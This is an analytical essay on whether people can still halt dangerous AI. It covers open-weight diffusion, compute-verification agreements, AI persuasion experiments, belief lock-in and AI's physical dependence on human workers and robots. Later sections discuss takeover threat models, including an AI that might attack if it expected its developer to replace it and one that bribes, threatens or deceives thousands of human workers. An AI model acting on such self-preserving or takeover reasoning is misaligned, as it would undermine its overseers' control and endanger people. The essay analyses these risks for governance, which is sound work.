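Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. According to Axios, US companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where such open-weight models are catching up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The Chinese government seems content with this. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) notes that President Xi signalled continued support for open models in July.

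A six-week delay by all the closed developers would use up nearly half of a three-month lead if their followers kept going at the same speed. The real margin may be larger, because the leading companies also have unreleased models and their followers might slow down if they had nobody to copy.

The short gap matters more because it leaves little time to prevent publication. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level of ability in January, people may be able to download something equivalent by April. A government could prevent the release before then, but it couldn't find and delete every copy afterwards. Publication is the most clearly irreversible of the mechanisms that might make lock-in permanent.

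A halt can't reverse the level of ability already released, but it could still prevent the next one. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040: Plan A* wants to ban the creation of new models, and gives humanity a 2% chance of keeping control if the big companies carry on as they are. But the commenter would let widely used models keep running, because they probably can't cause a loss of control however people combine them.

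Research results spread in the same way. Other developers could use the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, because Google's researchers published it. The same participant therefore wants governments to restrict publication of AI research, as they restrict nuclear research. The reply was that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. The AI Futures Project prefers transparency partly for that reason.

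### Why cheaper training makes a deal harder

Most proposals for an international agreement rely on monitoring large data centres, which works only as long as dangerous AI requires a great many chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that better methods have contributed more to recent progress than extra computing. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. A reply points out that Kaplan's figure doesn't cover all of the year's models, so the strongest may have needed more operations.

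An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips three months. Inspectors could probably find a site of that size, since it needs its own substation. But if better methods cut the computation required to a fifth every year, the same training could soon fit in a site that is much harder to find.

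| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,300 |
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 3 | 8 × 10²³ | 250 |

After three years, inspectors would be looking for a few racks in an ordinary office building. They would also have far more suspects, because a university or a criminal group can afford 250 chips.

Half-hearted agreements would fail first. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one participant asked what would keep a deal between the US and China stable if both governments knew an extremely efficient method for building superintelligence. Each could use it secretly and would know that the other could too. In the RAND game, a country that expects its rival to race will race, so the deal would hold only if both governments were too afraid of the technology to use it even when they expected the other to.

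Computing power still matters for discovering these methods, because researchers have to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If AI quadruples the labour, progress is four times as fast when computing also quadruples, but only 2.1 times as fast when a regulator holds computing constant. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share is less than half once the extra computing is counted separately, and that this favours limits on research computing. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

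Limits on computing can slow the discovery of methods that need less of it, but they can't make people forget methods already published. An agreement based on chips would therefore stop being effective once methods good enough to build dangerous AI on a few hundred chips became widely known. As long as the strongest models need large data centres, that point is still ahead, and governments could delay it by limiting research.

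Companies could also limit what their models can do instead of how many chips they use. Pachocki proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and cross each limit only once it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that the measure doesn't account for gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as programming. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still produce a much more capable model.

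### Who could still impose a halt

Russell describes the people pushing AI forward as a small group of chief executives, and they all depend on the same suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A few governments acting together could stop the supply of new chips without needing every country or programmer to agree. The chips that companies already own would keep working for years, so the halt would take effect slowly unless the governments also closed data centres.

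Some evidence suggests that chip restrictions work. Since November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely. This is a company's forecast rather than a measured effect, and it concerns a delay, not a halt. It does suggest that the US has some means of influencing an open-weight lead of a few months.

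Export controls may also make an agreement harder, because a country that can't buy chips has more reason to build its own and to distrust its rival's offers. Amodei wants the US both to keep the controls and to seek cooperation with China. These aims may be compatible if the US offers to relax the controls in return for inspections, but then the controls can't keep China permanently behind.

### Being able to stop but not wanting to

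*AI timelines and points of no return*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes between two points of no return, a distinction that applies to governments as well as companies. The *hard* point comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. The *soft* point comes when people still could turn them off but won't, for instance because the economy, the armed forces or their own relationships depend on AI. The author thinks the soft point is about as irrecoverable as the hard one and will quite likely come first.

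One small example, from the discussion beneath the post, is that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users because people liked it. But OpenAI lost little by bringing it back, and the episode is almost no evidence of whether people would keep a system they thought might kill them.

One commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence today can't be a point of no return. The author replied that the post should have been clearer. The soft point comes when everything is "so captive" that no independent will to govern remains, not when nobody happens to want regulation.

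A calculation shows how much it matters which of them describes the real situation. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a government able to stop AI also wants to. The chance that this happens at least once is 49% over three years and 89% over ten. If AI companies and AI systems gained so much influence over politics that the yearly chance fell to 2%, the chance over ten years would be only 18%, and fluctuating political will would give much less reason for hope.

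A government that could close its data centres but chooses not to can still prevent the outcome, so it hasn't passed the point of no return. But advocates who can't persuade that government may have passed their own.

The author believes some options are already gone. A single G20 country could once have made a ban on superintelligence its priority, but the author finds this inconceivable now. The commenter disagrees and imagines China's leader deciding that superintelligence must be stopped, ordering a secret study of feasible ways to stop it, and perhaps threatening nuclear war to force negotiations. In a democracy, mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power. The commenter admits that none of these scenarios is pleasant and any of them might fail.

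Recent events fit the commenter's view better. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises. Its Accord on Super Intelligence also calls for steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Members of the US Congress had already proposed emergency shutdown powers after the Hugging Face attack. The Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions.

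None of this amounts to a decision to stop, and China's support for open models works against stopping. But governments that were already captive would have little reason to discuss shutdown powers or to warn their own officials about extinction. The commenter has a different main worry about relying on elections, which is that four years may be too long to wait for the next one.

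## Experiments and surveys on persuasion and public judgement

An election can change a country's course on AI only if voters and politicians can still judge the danger. If AI damaged that ability first, people could reach the soft point of no return while AI systems were still too weak to seize anything. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) explains how this might happen.

Persuasion doesn't require general intelligence. A system that couldn't run a factory or design a weapon might still learn, from millions of conversations, which arguments work on which people. Kokotajlo expected political and religious movements to use such systems on outsiders and also on their own members, to strengthen the members' beliefs. The biggest movements would have the most data and money, so he thought the likely result was fewer and stronger ideologies. A society divided in this way would be worse at solving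 problems, including the problem of AI.

Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, defences to improve too, and public reasoning to get somewhat worse, but he didn't predict mass insanity. He gave a 5% chance that the problem mattered more than alignment. The most persuasive systems in recent experiments are general-purpose models that also write software, so AI has not since become persuasive while staying weak at everything else. Persuasion could still cause harm before AI's other abilities do, as it does in *AI 2027*.

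Deliberate persuasion is one route to this outcome, but it could also happen without anyone intending it. People might come to depend on AI for judgements they used to make themselves, or models might learn opinions from people's text and repeat them to other people, until society loses the variety of views it needs to correct its mistakes. This is close to the cultural part of gradual disempowerment.

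### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

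| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

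The AI probably won by supplying more material. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who had received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. People who can't filter out false claims have to rely on the AI's honesty, which is up to whoever builds and instructs it.

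In the fourth experiment, the AI also led people to give more to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

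How much this matters depends on how often people have such conversations. If the effect fades steadily and the effects of repeated conversations add up, one conversation every ten months would never move people more than about 15 points from their original view, while one a month could eventually move them 74. The second figure is surely too high, because an argument loses force when people hear it again, but the difference could clearly still be large.

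### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Persuasive conversations seem to be rare in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they divided the users at random into three groups:

- One group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- Another got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
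- The rest kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). These figures measure how many people changed sides, so they aren't comparable with the points on Hackenburg's scale. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for hidden persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

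The hidden chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, although the researchers had chosen a subject that fits easily into talk about jobs and money. Its mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users still rated the hidden chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Cruder attempts are easier to notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball, and the *New York Times* reported it the same month.

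The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as the AI's did in the British experiments, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 within ten months, not far above the hidden chatbot's 0.034. But timing doesn't explain the whole difference, because even among users who had given the hidden chatbot an opening within the last day, its effect was about 0.10, less than a third of the open conversation's.

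A company would therefore struggle to sway a whole electorate in secret, at least by changing a chatbot's instructions. The experiment is much less reassuring about attempts to sway a small number of powerful people. A minister who asks an AI system to summarize the arguments about AI regulation has already raised the subject and will probably read the whole answer.

Another test on the same platform is closer to the minister's situation. Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably or give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. An AI might need to influence only a few people, as in Kokotajlo's argument about economic growth, and a survey of the public wouldn't detect that.

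Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly. This should work well for a public chatbot but would be harder with a system that advised one ministry in private and could tell an auditor from a minister.

### Relying on AI for judgement

People could also get worse at reasoning without anyone trying to mislead them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, some participants could use GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems and then had to work on three more without it. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

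This gap was probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who couldn't solve the easier problems, but the AI helped some weak participants solve them. The second experiment fixed this by testing all 667 participants before any could use AI. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. A third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension.

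How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A drop of six percentage points in scores on a fractions test is weak evidence about a country's ability to judge AI policy. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. They also took the final test immediately after losing access to the AI, so a brief loss of effort would look the same as a lasting loss of skill.

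*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reliance on AI. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over one step, such as a long division, and stays in charge of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. The study found that students retained less knowledge when they used generative AI, and notes that calculators and spreadsheets hadn't caused such a decline. If voters surrendered their judgement about AI to AI, they would have no independent way to notice if it misled them.

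Few people seem to do this in politics yet. About one in four American adults uses chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). But only 10% of respondents to a September 2026 AP-NORC poll had used or planned to use AI to decide how to vote (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude that month, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

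### Models that learn from the people they advise

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a certain bank is unsafe. The developer trains the next model on conversations like this one, and when he uses that model, he reads that many people think the bank is unsafe. He becomes more confident because he takes this as independent confirmation, although it is partly based on his own opinion. The developer then trains another model on conversations that reflect his greater confidence.

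Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turn this loop into a mathematical model. A number of people, *n*, try to estimate some quantity, and each of them keeps receiving new evidence. One AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The AI gives each person's belief a weight *a*, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight *b*, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. The outcome depends on the product

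*n* × *a* × *b*

If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the group becomes confident in a false answer, and new evidence never corrects it.

The product is the factor by which the group's confidence changes on each round trip from people to the AI and back. If it is 0.9, an early mistake shrinks on every trip, but if it is 1.1, the mistake is 117 times its original size after 50 trips. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so it can't catch up with a mistake that grows exponentially.

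Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, because with 100 people, weights above 0.1 are enough to meet it. But if the AI gives each of the 100 people a weight of one hundredth, the product equals *b*, and the group locks in only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out conversations between people, fact-checking, and anything the AI learns independently of its users, all of which could correct a mistake.

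The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of these results were statistically significant. What people type into a chatbot is an imperfect guide to what they believe, and Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

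*Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which using AI made people's ideas slightly more alike. Including people in groups of AI systems may help preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of only AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

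### What people believe so far

Americans have neither dismissed the danger of AI nor divided over it along party lines, as they probably would have if AI had already ruined public judgement in the way Kokotajlo feared. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast, and about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported similar figures of 63% and 2%.

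Question wording doesn't explain Americans' negative views of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked about AI in different ways, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

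Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more without trusting it more, and that their views of it had worsened. If people act on that distrust, the kind of lock-in that Qiu and colleagues describe becomes less likely.

These polls are good evidence that nobody has yet talked the American public out of worrying about AI, but weaker evidence that the public reasons well, since people can worry for bad reasons. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so the concern may not lead to any particular policy. American opinion is also unusual. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed.

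AI can also improve people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. *Just the Facts* (2026) combined three such experiments with 2,594 people and found that the conversations worked better on those who trusted AI more. That trust would be dangerous if the AI argued for something false, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI can also persuade people of conspiracy theories. So AI could make the public better or worse informed, depending largely on what developers and users tell it to do.

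### When the damage would be irreversible

Societies eventually correct some of their false beliefs because some people keep disagreeing and can point to evidence that doesn't depend on the error. False beliefs would become irreversible if AI removed the dissenters, the independent evidence, or people's wish to check. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay observed that a change in values might be permanent simply because people with the new values wouldn't want the old ones back.

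Persuasion that loses 85% of its effect in ten months is harmful but reversible, because opinion drifts back unless someone keeps persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. Such people are easy to mislead, but another conversation might change their minds again. In Kokotajlo's ideologies, AI would instead be used to make members hard to persuade. Neither Hackenburg's experiments nor Velez's tested whether AI can do this.

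Temporary damage to public judgement could still be decisive if it lasted until AI could no longer be stopped. Suppose AI-driven propaganda makes a country dismiss the danger from 2029 to 2034, an AI becomes unstoppable in 2032, and the public sees the harm in 2035. The country recovers its judgement two years too late to stop the AI. The government could have acted until 2032, three years before the harm became visible, but campaigners who first had to convince the country had only until 2029, six years before.

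Short experiments can't show whether damage of this kind will last. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, a group that will find the truth and a group that will lock in a mistake look almost the same at first. After one round trip, an echo that shrinks to 0.9 of its size and one that grows to 1.1 differ by only about a fifth. A round trip includes training a new model on what people have written, which can take months, so an eight-week experiment may end before the first round trip is complete.

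Experiments also compare people who have used a particular AI with people who haven't, while the claim is about a society in which nearly everyone uses one. In such a society, rival campaigns with equally good AI might cancel each other out, or small effects might build up as people influence their friends. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that there may no longer be a human baseline free of AI influence. If the comparison group also reads AI-written text every day, an experiment will miss the effects that both groups share.

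Longer trials would help, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments on their own users, whose conversations they can follow for years. To test for irreversibility, researchers would also have to remove the influence and see whether people recover. The study of AI that promotes conspiracy theories did a brief version of this by measuring belief before the conversation, after it, and again after a debriefing. Repeating the last measurement a year later, among people who had kept using AI, would be a much harder test.

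## Evidence that people keep leverage until late

In the example of a country misled by propaganda, people recovered their judgement in 2034, two years after an AI had become unstoppable. They would have had a better chance if the AI had still needed people to run its power stations and make its chips. This physical dependence is the main reason to think late intervention could work. AI models can improve greatly within months, but mines, power grids and chip factories take years to build, and people still operate nearly all of them.

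### Why killing everyone would doom today's AI

Yudkowsky has compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that killed everyone today would soon run out of electricity, because people run the power stations and make their spare parts. Its processors last about five to seven years, and the supply chain that makes them is one of the most complicated ever created. Each step depends on a few companies, and much of the knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job.

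A clever AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it couldn't be confident without practice. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead enslave or persuade people who have the skills, but it would need a great many of them, spread across the world. The argument assumes the AI has long-term goals. An AI without them might not mind destroying itself, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

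One reader objected that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's point of view. A bigger limitation is that the argument is only about AI killing everyone. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while they still needed people for physical work. Their dependence on people would then delay the killing but not the loss of control, as it does in *AI 2027*. This dependence shortens the gap between the point of no return and visible catastrophe only if people can use it as leverage, and otherwise lengthens it.

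### When AI might stop needing people

Cotra's post defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The robots would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and put up buildings to house them. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

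In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee gives less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. Both forecasts are informed guesses, not the output of a model.

Lee's view comes largely from watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he went to see wheeled boxes that delivered lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

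Lee and Cotra disagree about robot hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Lee doesn't think current robots come close. Cotra suspects that robots have been limited more by their brains than by their bodies, in which case better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

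Lee is more worried about repair. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a robot might need a new elbow motor every week. If production doubles every year and each robot lasts one year, the working fleet reaches any given size a year later than if robots lasted forever. If each robot lasts a week, the delay is about six years. The effect on sales would be worse, because few customers would want a robot that breaks every week, and production would then stop doubling.

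They also disagree about what engineers know but have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production can't keep up with demand, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee suspects that factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to deal with unusual faults. Handling those faults would be the hardest part to learn, but an AI that had worked beside the engineers for years would start with much more than textbooks.

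Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might do without humanoid robots by directing people and robots in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

### How many robots there are

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). They shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, so the total for the year should pass 50,000. Production is growing faster than some forecasters expected. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

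The table shows when the world would have built a given number of humanoids, starting from 50,000 in 2026 and assuming none wear out.

| Humanoids needed | If production doubles every year | If it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2030 | 2032 |
| 10 million | 2033 | 2038 |
| 100 million | 2036 | 2045 |
| 1 billion | 2040 | 2052 |

Steady annual doubling would produce 100 million robots at about the time Cotra expects self-sufficiency. Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign he was wrong. The latest figures suggest such a rise, but most of the third quarter's growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, and robots that entertain visitors don't replace power station workers. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that Chinese companies have shown they can build humanoids at scale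 and now have to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough.

### What robots learned in late 2026

Robots' abilities have improved even faster than their numbers. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, it painted strikingly well.

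Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robotics benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time took a year to rise from 17% to 25%, then rose to 43% in three months. Performance on precision tasks also improved sharply, after a year without measurable progress. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. Robot bodies can't have changed much in three months, so these gains are good evidence for Cotra's view that the main limitation was the AI controlling them.

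The same models still fail often. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid, then attempted them in new rooms. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In another simulated test, reported in 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading general-purpose models all did worse than a specialized robot model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and succeeded only after a hint to hold the handles.

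Results from real factories are harder to interpret. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. The company had already tried it at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where humanoids picked metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in order with 96% success. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company didn't say how many attempts the robots made or how fast they worked. At that success rate, a robot that handled 1,000 brackets a day would get about 40 wrong, and somebody would have to fix them. This fits Lee's prediction that companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest.

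Lee has become more interested in the speed of progress. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares Google's RT-2 robot model of July 2023 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that showed researchers what was possible. Claude Code, a capable programming agent, came five years after GPT-3. If robotics took as long, robots would reach a similar stage around 2028. The recent results therefore support Cotra's view of robot brains, but they provide almost no evidence about how long robots last or whether AI can learn the unwritten skills of chip making.

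### Dependence without leverage

Even if Lee is right about robots, people may not be able to use AI's dependence on humans as leverage. An engineer has no reason to cut off an AI that seems to be working well. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, officials needed a week to learn they were facing AI agents.

How hard it would be for people to act together also depends on what they are withholding. Suppose an AI could run on electricity from any of five countries, and each has an 80% chance of cutting it off. If they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is only 33%. Suppose instead that the AI needs chipmaking parts from each of five companies that nobody can replace, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, again independently. The chance that at least one refuses is 67%. Chips are a better source of leverage than electricity, but a slower one, since the AI could use its existing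 chips for years.

An AI might also direct people instead of replacing them. Cotra asked Lee about an AI using unskilled workers who wore cameras and followed its instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that an AI could in principle run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people because physical work is so spread out. For example, getting a resource from a mine in Chile would require someone at the mine.

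Cotra guesses that today's AI also needs tens of millions of people, but she thinks that with millions of robots it might eventually need only thousands. To keep 50 million people working, an AI would need the support of whole countries, or at least their ignorance, but if it needed only 5,000 people, it could bribe, threaten or deceive them. Many of the 5,000 wouldn't need to know whom they were working for, just as people who repair power lines don't know which computers use the electricity.

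An AI might not need a working industry before it attacked, if it was confident it could rebuild one later. People would leave behind warehouses full of chips and solar panels that last about 30 years. Suppose one AI with human-level skills survives with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, and doubles its numbers every three months by salvaging parts. It would have about a million copies after five years, and could then learn to make simple chips slowly and inefficiently. The doubling time is invented, and one fault the robots couldn't repair might end the project. An AI with a good peaceful alternative would be foolish to try this, but one that expected its developer to replace it next month might take the risk.

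The most serious weakness in the AI Impacts argument is its assumption that practice would expose the AI. If companies use AI to run factories and power grids, it can practise openly. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI could do it. People would then be building the AI's industry for it, even if the rest of the economy adopted AI slowly. She also expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the few remaining workers are replaceable, so people could lose their leverage without knowing it.

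### Measures of last resort

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the US might be able to take quickly and alone if a dangerous AI had spread, or was about to spread, around the world.

| Measure | Likely effect on the AI | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Very uncertain, because buildings and modern electronics offer some protection and global coverage would need a great many weapons | Could cripple power grids and communications, and would look to other countries like a nuclear first strike |
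| Shutting down the internet | Would slow the AI's spread but not remove it, and probably couldn't be complete | Would disrupt finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces |
| Specialized AI that competes with the rogue AI for computing power or hunts it down | More promising than the alternatives, but highly speculative | Less destructive, though people could lose control of this AI too |

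Vermeer concludes that existing tools, even in combination, may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide. An electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it harmed the AI's ability to threaten people more than people's ability to respond, and an AI with protected robots and backup copies might recover first. Countries would have better options if they had agreed on plans beforehand, but Vermeer puts most weight on preventing such a crisis.

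These conclusions do less damage to the case for late intervention than they appear to, because they apply to intervening after an AI has spread and become self-sufficient, not to every intervention after an AI has become powerful. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, so it no longer physically depends on people. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, because they wouldn't work worldwide, but suggests that they would probably be better than a pulse when people know where the AI is running.

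A different RAND paper gives a more optimistic view of protecting infrastructure, even from superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies that human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards RAND recommends. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, got into equipment that was disconnected from the internet. The reply describes requiring several people to approve a dangerous action as more promising. If an AI had an independent 30% chance of persuading each of five guards, it would persuade all five only 0.24% of the time. If the same argument worked on all of them or none, the chance would still be 30%.

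The reply also points out that protecting infrastructure could take years and that governments are unlikely to start until leaders, and probably the public, believe in the danger. Late intervention may therefore depend on preparations that people have to make early.

### Help from trustworthy AI

People might have other AIs to help them fight a misaligned one. Vermeer notes that a rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices, while an AI that worked for people could use entire data centres. If the defenders had 100 times as much computing power, and effectiveness were proportional to it, they could lose 90% of their AI's effectiveness to safety restrictions and still have a tenfold advantage.

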